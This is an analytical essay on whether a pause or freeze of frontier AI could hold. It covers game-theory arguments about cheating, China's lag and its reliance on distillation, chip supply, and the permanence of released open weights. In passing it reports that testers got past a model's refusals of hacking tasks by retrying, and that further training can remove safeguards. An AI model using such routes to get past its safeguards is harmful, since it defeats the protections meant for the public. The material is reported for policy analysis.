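A contributor to the forum LessWrong goes much further and argues in *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* that no rational government could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Rivals can cooperate when they expect to keep dealing with each other, because cheating now would lose them future cooperation. This is roughly why nuclear deterrence has held. Superintelligence might permanently end these repeated dealings, since the first country to pass some threshold could improve faster than everyone else until the others gave up. It could also pass the threshold in secret, because a dangerous research programme may look like safety work until it succeeds, whereas everybody notices a nuclear explosion.

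The post then applies minimax regret, a rule for choosing when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. Regret is how much better off you would have been had you chosen differently, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 100, the present situation 10, subordination to a rival 0, and exposure as a cheat −20. A country that pauses while its rival cheats and wins could have a regret as high as 100, while a country that cheats and gets caught has a regret of only 30. So every country that follows the rule cheats.

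The conclusion depends on which outcomes are listed. In the comments, a critic pointed out that the AI itself might win, and the country that cheated would then lose along with everyone else. If that outcome is added with a value of −1,000, a country that cheats could regret 1,010, so the rule favors pausing. This holds however unlikely the outcome is, because minimax regret ignores probabilities. The contributor accepted that the model assumes winning has a positive value, and that with a risk of catastrophe the prize becomes a lottery. The critic added that a longer pause could improve everyone's odds as researchers learn to build such systems safely, so a country might have no reason to cheat early.

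Two of the post's other objections are harder to dismiss. Even if a pause gave researchers more time, the contributor doubts they could agree on whether safety had improved, since the same data can seem to support either view. A pause would also leave AI development to the countries most willing to cut corners, so the one that broke it might well be the most reckless. The claim about secrecy is weaker. The critic suggested that banning very advanced chip factories and giant data centres would make verification simple, if painful. The contributor replied that capability is what matters, and that better algorithms might deliver it with less compute. But a treaty doesn't need certain detection. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. A treaty would be impossible only if that chance were close to zero or one undetected success were worth almost any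 risk.

### Whether governments have these payoffs

Every result so far depends on how much governments value control compared with survival. If strategic control is worth less than 2 in Gan's formulas instead of 4, and the other inputs stay the same, each country does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so both pause without inspectors. If control is still worth 4 but one country advancing alone carries more than a 34% risk of catastrophe, instead of 20%, a country no longer gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its word. Each country would then pause if it trusted the other to pause. Inspectors would have a much easier job, since they would only need to reassure each side that the other is pausing.

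Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing and dispute its payoffs. They argue that racing raises several kinds of risk, that winning may be worth less than supporters of racing think, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too. They conclude that racing is not in a country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model includes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and a scale for the winner's advantage, from nothing to winner-takes-all. It also allows for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, because a front-runner that is sure of winning has more reason to race. Setting the winner's advantage near the top of the scale assumes much of the case for racing.

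People may also make choices that their payoffs don't favour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money at once, but it added to the risk faced by the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also pushed them towards unsafe development. The participants were individuals playing for modest stakes under known rules, and each player's risk fell on that player alone, whereas an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone. But if officials behave similarly, a government could abandon a pause that its payoffs favoured keeping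 because it believed it was losing.

Models can give negotiators conditions that a pause must meet. The burden of inspections must be smaller than the pause's benefits, each side must be able to respond faster than its rival can catch up, and the rival must believe the threat to restart. Models cannot show whether Washington or Beijing would accept a 10-point rise in the risk of catastrophe in exchange for sole control of AI, and neither government has published an answer.

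## How far China and other states could go alone

In Gan's example, the follower is about half a year behind and relies heavily on the leader's work. Researchers have measured China's lag many times, but its reliance on American work is much harder to measure. That reliance largely determines what would happen if only the United States stopped.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests of AI models into a single score. According to its figures, which run to December 2025, the top-scoring model has always been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, slightly below the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. By September, OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.

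The scores are uncertain. Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 153, about the gap between the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. A lag estimated from one model could easily be off by several months, so the average over three years is more reliable.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

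p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and stretches the scale so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, a score of 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI put the lag at eight months, because V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

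DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months, but DeepSeek and CAISI had chosen different tests. V4 came close to the American models on public mathematics and science questions, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. An independent analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern, putting Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

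This helps explain why reports that China has caught up keep appearing. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 doubts that such results settle the matter and notes that OpenAI had released one of the beaten models, GPT-5.6 Sol, only seven days before Kimi K3. A week after Kimi K3's launch, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models achieved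 it on an average of 20.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means little because the rating scale has no natural zero. The 39-point lead implies that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time, though many of them probably ask questions that both models answer well.

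In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on LiveBench, another public benchmark, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Only three of the 15 models ranked there were Chinese. Estimates of the lag in months haven't fallen in the same way. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours whose author favours slowing AI down if safety requires it, reports that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models now score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months.

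| Period | Yardstick | Chinese models behind by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI's tests, some of them private | 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Public tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Hindustan Times |
| Late 2026 | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |
| October 2026 | LiveBench | 3% of the score | Mint |
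| November 2026 | Forecast | up to 9 months | Ahmed |

The lag has therefore moved up and down without clearly shrinking. Even if the lag stays steady, the gap in ability can widen. If the length of programming tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as scaling01 says, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long as its follower can.

### What China takes from American work

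*China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. China keeps up through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions, records its answers and if possible its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. American companies have no stronger model to imitate, so they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from those that work. This takes a lot of computing power. Post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and was on course for 55% by late 2026, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Qian cites.

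Distillation works. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. How much Chinese companies have taken from American models is less certain, because most of the numbers come from the companies making the complaints. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In her testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) also cites material that OpenAI and Google have published on distillation. China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

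Some evidence of distillation does not depend on the American companies. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found descriptions of distillation methods, including the kind that American firms forbid. Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones, and some have introduced themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This evidence shows that distillation happens, but not how much slower Chinese progress would be without it.

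The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the effect of distillation by comparing computing power. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, which by itself should put China about 13 months behind. The actual lag is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, and distillation is worth as much as quadrupling China's chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, also in Washington, likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The weakness of IFP's method is that it attributes to distillation everything that compute does not explain, including good Chinese ideas.

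Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine, and that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Beren (2026) says in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distillation gives a useful head start to a model that is learning to reason, but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek's R1 scored 139 in January 2025 after training on about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 scored about the same a month later after using nearly 90 times as much. R1's efficiency could come from copying or from skill. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, later reached the same score with roughly as much compute as R1, so a model can be this efficient without being Chinese or copied.

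Two recent changes may show how much distillation helps Chinese companies keep up. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told his staff in July that it would stop using distillation. He acknowledged that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind, but he thought a company that distils would struggle to surpass the leader, even if it kept closing the gap. Anthropic has tightened its defences and says distillers now harvest 90–99% less data, though it doubts the measures will work permanently. If IFP is right, the Chinese lag should grow towards a year during 2027. Ahmed's figure of nine months would fit that, but he also lists export controls among the causes, so the effect of distillation will be hard to isolate.

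Zhang's distinction between matching the frontier and passing it is central to the argument about a freeze. Once the United States had stopped, Chinese companies could go on learning from the last American models until they had nothing left to learn. To go further, they would have to advance the frontier themselves, as American companies do now, but with far less compute. However, a copied model might be good enough to help design the next one. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, the Chinese company MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Researchers at Chinese laboratories are more doubtful. They suggest that AI which builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have.

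China also draws on American work through researchers who move there, though most move the other way. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, Qian reports, and people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Qian concludes that China would not gain enough talent from an American slowdown to matter. A freeze might be different, because a ban on training new models would remove or weaken two of the three attractions of American laboratories she lists, compute and contact with the frontier, leaving only salaries. Some researchers of Chinese origin would presumably rather continue their work in China than stop it.

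### Chips, and who would buy them during a freeze

Estimates of China's share of AI compute differ because they measure different things. The 16-fold American advantage implies that China holds about 6% of the two countries' combined total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a fivefold advantage, which implies 17%. The post estimates that Chinese firms spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025 and paid around 60% more for the same compute because of sanctions. By one later measure, the spending gap is wider. Goldman Sachs projections for 2026, as cited by Heffernan, a secondary source, put capital spending at $764 billion for the largest American technology companies and $102 billion for the largest Chinese ones.

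China struggles to make advanced chips because it cannot buy the best machines for making them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds these machines, and the Dutch and American governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need very fast memory, which China cannot make in sufficient quantity and which American rules have barred it from buying since December 2024. Only about 16% of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is making this year use Chinese memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. 80,000 Hours estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for running Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a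 few more years.

China has more compute than its factories could supply because it still gets American hardware. Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, in January 2026. Chinese firms bought over a million Nvidia gaming and design cards this year, which fall just under the export limits. Smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Renting is the biggest channel, and American rules allow it. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Based on 80,000 Hours' figures, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

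A US freeze would free up a lot of hardware. SemiAnalysis projected that training in all its forms would take about 62% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026. If the law forbade training, the two companies could use some of that capacity to serve customers, since Amazon says it cannot meet demand for computing power this year or next. They would also have reason to rent out the rest and buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would want other buyers. With a 16-fold difference in compute, Chinese firms could quadruple theirs by adding less than a fifth of what the United States has. By IFP's arithmetic, that would help them as much as all their distillation does. If a freeze left the chip trade open, China could therefore gain enough hardware to make up for losing new US models to copy.

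If the United States stopped both training and selling, China would be much worse off. American authorities could order cloud companies to stop renting computing power to China, which would then have to expand using its own chips. If China lost all its American chips and kept only the remaining third of its compute, it would have about a forty-eighth of the American total, a lag of about 18 months by IFP's rule of thumb. That is an extreme case, because the American chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working for years. Smuggling would also become more profitable, though Washington can limit it to some extent. When it threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

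China's advantage in electricity would not make up for a shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Qian points out that a data centre without advanced chips cannot turn spare power into compute. Cheap power makes less efficient chips more affordable to run. This would matter more in a freeze of ten years or more, because Chinese chipmakers would have time to improve. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls gain time but denies that they can decide who leads. Gaining time might be enough for a pause of a year or two, but not for a freeze.

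### Whether China would go on regardless

The usual argument assumes that China would keep building AI whatever the United States did, and Chinese officials have given little sign otherwise. Businessweek's October survey of the race, published in Spanish by El Financiero as *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), found neither the Trump administration nor Beijing inclined to slow down, and senior advisers in Hong Kong have since put development first. Chinese companies are ambitious too. When Elon Musk predicted in June that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing laboratory Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long".

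But Beijing has already slowed its own laboratories for another purpose. When Washington approved the H200, the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. This deprived them of compute they badly wanted. The aim was to make China stronger later, and the decision was not made out of concern for safety, but it shows that the Chinese state can hold back its AI companies and will accept slower progress when it sees a good enough reason. ByteDance made a similar trade when it stopped distilling.

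Money may matter as much as policy in how far China goes. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the Chinese industry might stay unprofitable until 2030. Copying an existing capability costs much less than discovering a new one. If American companies stopped, a Chinese company could reach the frontier cheaply and sell a model as good as any other. It would still have rivals at home, but none abroad forcing it to spend more. The state could pay for advances beyond the frontier, but it would have to decide to do so.

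China might well decide to go on alone. In Gan's game, a country whose rival has stopped gains the most by advancing alone. Chinese leaders could read a costly American halt as proof that Washington fears the technology, or as an opportunity. The first reading is more likely if American officials explain the danger and share their evidence. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to work out joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. IFP also wants a longer American lead, through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Those measures would give the United States more time, but Beijing may find it hard to believe the danger is shared while Washington uses that time to pull further ahead.

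If American laboratories stopped advancing the frontier of AI, it seems almost certain that Chinese laboratories would at least try to catch up. Whether they would then go further depends on decisions that Beijing has not had to make, because China has never led in AI.

### Other states

If both the United States and China stopped, the next candidates would be far weaker. France's best-known developer, Mistral, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index with Medium 3 in May 2025. That was roughly seven months after Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached about the same level, and China's DeepSeek had already scored 139 with R1 in January. The margin of error is wide, however, and the figure is old. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom because the laboratory has its headquarters in London, and its Gemini 3 Pro was among the top scorers at the end of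 2025. But its owner is American, and an American freeze that applied to Google would probably stop most of its work in London. The British government could let the staff found a new company, which would need its own chips and money.

South Korea and Japan matter more as suppliers. Korean companies make most of the world's fast memory for AI chips, and Japanese companies make machines and materials that chip factories need. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large data centres, but they fill them with American chips, which they need Washington's permission to buy. None of these four countries has a developer with a record of building frontier models.

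A state outside the agreement could start from the best open-weight models, which trailed the closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. It could also hire researchers whom the freeze had left idle and buy chips that American and Chinese companies no longer wanted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a scenario in which China and the members of NATO sign a compute cap. France and the United Kingdom would be inside it, while South Korea, Japan and the two Gulf states could be outside. In the scenario, one of the outsiders gets enough chips for a training run at the cap, which puts it roughly level with the leading signatories. Companies have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. Finke therefore recommends that members be able to leave the agreement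 at four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead.

An outsider could overtake the signatories more easily under a freeze than under Finke's cap, which would let them keep improving their models through better data and algorithms. Under a freeze, the outsider would need only to match their existing models and then go one step further. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which international law accepts in some cases as a reason to leave a treaty. A fairly small country might therefore cause the freeze to collapse without building a more advanced system.

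Any state other than the United States or China would first have to get the hardware, and those two would have most of the leverage over the supply. Getting a large number of advanced chips depends on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, or on China's own struggling industry. If Washington and Beijing both wanted the freeze to hold, they could refuse chips to any state that kept training, and Malaysia's response to American pressure suggests that a threat would often be enough. So in the first few years, a third state probably could not advance frontier AI if both opposed it. It could if either one allowed it, perhaps because that government wanted the work to continue somewhere inspectors did not reach. After ten or twenty years, a third state's chances would depend on how many countries had learned to make good chips and how many chips a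 frontier model required.

### Why the lag does not give the catch-up time

Researchers measured every lag given above while the leader was still advancing. Three followers could each be seven months behind, with the first doing all its own research, the second only copying, and the third getting 80% of its progress from the leader, the share Gan calculated. As long as the leader keeps advancing and each follower keeps pace, all three show the same steady lag. If the leader stops, the first follower catches up in seven months and then passes it, the third takes about fourteen months to catch up, and the second never quite does.

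China's lag has been steady since 2023. That fits a rival that depends on American progress and, equally well, one that does its own work at the same speed after a late start. ByteDance's decision and Anthropic's crackdown can help to tell these apart, because they reduce copying while American companies continue to advance. But they affect only distillation. Chinese companies can still use published research and rented chips, and can still see from American models what is possible. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever American companies have built but not released, so the last American system before a freeze might be further ahead than the figures suggest.

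There has been no long period in which the American frontier stood still while China kept working, so there is no direct evidence of how far China could go alone. American companies have planned their recent halts to last only weeks, and halts that short would hardly show up in tests that can estimate China's lag only to within a few months.

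## What released model weights make irreversible

An American freeze would not remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, whatever Beijing decided. A model's weights are its trained parameters, a very long list of numbers. Most leading American companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access to the models.

### Why nobody can take a release back

The company behind a closed model can monitor its use, ban customers, repair its safeguards and withdraw it. A developer that releases a model's weights loses these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Other people can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

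Safeguards that a developer trains into a model do not last either. DeepSeek's open V4 Pro model occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that a little further training can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. They also doubt that licences prevent misuse, citing allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

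In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner to use two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No order could switch off GLM-5.3 for everyone, because the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the model's weights on 28 August. By early September, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had counted 410,074 downloads, though one user can account for many of them.

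Khawam thinks that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government could order websites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. This would stop many users, because the strongest open models need more memory than a home computer has. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters. At one byte each they fill about 750 GB, which a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 GB. That is little more than two bits per parameter, so it must refer to a heavily compressed copy. Even this copy would fill seven of the largest gaming cards. Running the model takes less computation than its size suggests, because it uses only about 40 billion parameters at a time, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026).

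A university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could therefore keep GLM-5.3 running whatever the cloud companies did. People with only a home computer would be limited to smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. They catch up because developers keep training better small models. If a freeze stopped that training too, home users would have to wait for computers with enough memory to run the large models.

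### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the most recent closed models that an open model can match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier found a gap of three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

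The 5% rule favors open models. If Epoch required an open model's own score to exceed the closed model's, the 2026 gap would be six months. Epoch also thinks its figures may understate the gap, because private tests and unreleased closed models would widen it. They would also widen China's lag.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a similar method with another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. As with China's lag, the 3.4 months do not give the time that Z.ai would need to reach 60.

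AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require long planning, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI warns that its results don't apply to abilities other than hacking. They also don't predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

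| Period | Yardstick | Open models behind by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch's general index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking tests | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch's general index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
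| September 2026 | Furniture-assembly photos | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The two latest figures are at the high end, but they come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap is widening. A freeze that began today would probably leave open models between four and seven months behind the best closed ones.

Chinese companies make the leading open models. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with two other open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and with two closed American models.

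| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 66.9 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Hard academic questions, with tools | 62.5 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Exploiting flaws in six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 70 | not given | 247 | 293 |

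These results come from Z.ai, which had reason to choose tests that favored its own model, GLM-5.3. Even so, the closed models solved about twice as many of the exploitation tasks as GLM-5.3 did.

### Floor and ceiling

Once a model's weights are published, people can keep using AI at least that capable. A rollback to the AI of 2023 would require people to destroy or abandon every later open model, including copies on machines that no government knows about. An attempted rollback could make those models rarer and more expensive to use, but it could not get rid of them.

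The abilities that released weights make permanent include harmful ones. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the fix before users receive the update, so attackers can see where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A freeze imposed the next day would not have removed that ability.

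An AI freeze tries to stop anyone from surpassing the most capable AI that exists. Governments could achieve that for decades while millions of people went on running GLM-5.3, so being unable to recall a released model is no evidence that a freeze would fail. Released weights would defeat a freeze only if somebody used them to build or run something better than the best AI of the day.

### How much a released model can still improve

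Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the base model of GLM-5.2, which it published in June, and says that every gain came from new post-training. In about two months, the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which sets long tasks at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The number of flaws the model could exploit in six hours rose from 39 to 130. Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but an outside firm, Proximal, ran another software engineering test. GLM-5.3 scored 78% on that test and Fable 5 scored 88%, according to the business news site KrASIA.

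DeepSeek had already done something similar. It published its V3 model in December 2024 and then built R1, a reasoning model, on top of it. On Epoch AI's independent index, V3 scored 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142. That nine-point gain is slightly more than the gap between open and closed models in early 2026. The extra training took about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of what V3 had needed and about a thirtieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, so a compute cap set at GPT-4's level would not have stopped it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a third case, in which DeepSeek improved its smaller V4 Flash model through new post-training alone.

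In all three cases, however, stronger closed models already existed. Before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason works, and GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models on most tests. These gains show that a follower can catch up cheaply from published weights, but not whether it could pass the last closed model with nobody left to follow. Building on published weights also takes a capable team and many chips. In GLM-5.3's first days on Hugging Face, users posted 37 compressed versions of it but only three that they had trained further.

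A model can also do more without any further training if it gets more computing power when it is used. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures models' hacking ability by how long tasks take human experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with a higher limit of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. The paper also found that the figure for new models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the higher limit equaled about ten months of progress. Some of that gain may be luck, since rerunning only the failed tasks can add successes but not remove any.

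Z.ai's tests show smaller gains. Tripling the time from two to six hours raised the number of tasks solved from 29 to 39 for GLM-5.2, from 105 to 130 for GLM-5.3 and from 216 to 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 solved far fewer tasks in six hours than GLM-5.3 did in two, so extra time was a poor substitute for better training. Better software around a model would help too. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

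After a freeze, existing models would keep improving for a while as users gave them more computing power and better tools. The same methods would work on closed models, so the most capable AI would improve somewhat even if nobody broke the rules. But the measured gains are equivalent to months of ordinary progress, and each further gain from added computing power requires a larger increase than the last, so decades of progress would require new training.

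### Who decides what to publish

New open weights come from a few companies that sometimes choose to keep a model's weights private. Meta published its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it offered its new flagship, Muse Spark, only as a service. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 before its weights were available and promised to release them at the end of July.

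Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It used the time for safety tests and extra safeguards, then published the weights under a stricter licence. GLM-5.2 had come with the permissive MIT licence and a promise of "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. GLM-5.3's licence requires some hosting companies with revenue above a threshold to pass a security review by Z.ai, but it cannot stop someone who already has the files and ignores the terms.

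Governments could make the decision for the companies. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the talks lasted a month and covered unreleased models. It quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who expects China to face the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous. The talks had not stopped open releases by the following month, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

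The United States has gone easier on open models than on closed ones. In June President Trump asked companies to show the government any new model with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before release. His order ruled out compulsory licensing (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). In August officials told companies that open models made in the United States would be exempt from government review, the Wall Street Journal reported (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The administration had not published the rules by mid-October, so it was unclear which models they covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes through the gaps. The exemption leaves out the models for which early testing matters most, because the maker of an open model cannot withdraw it if testers find a problem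 after release, while the maker of a closed model can.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice advises developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to take safety measures before release, and acknowledges that open models are difficult to monitor afterwards. The EU's AI Act adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training the April version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under that threshold.

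### Whether restricting American releases would help

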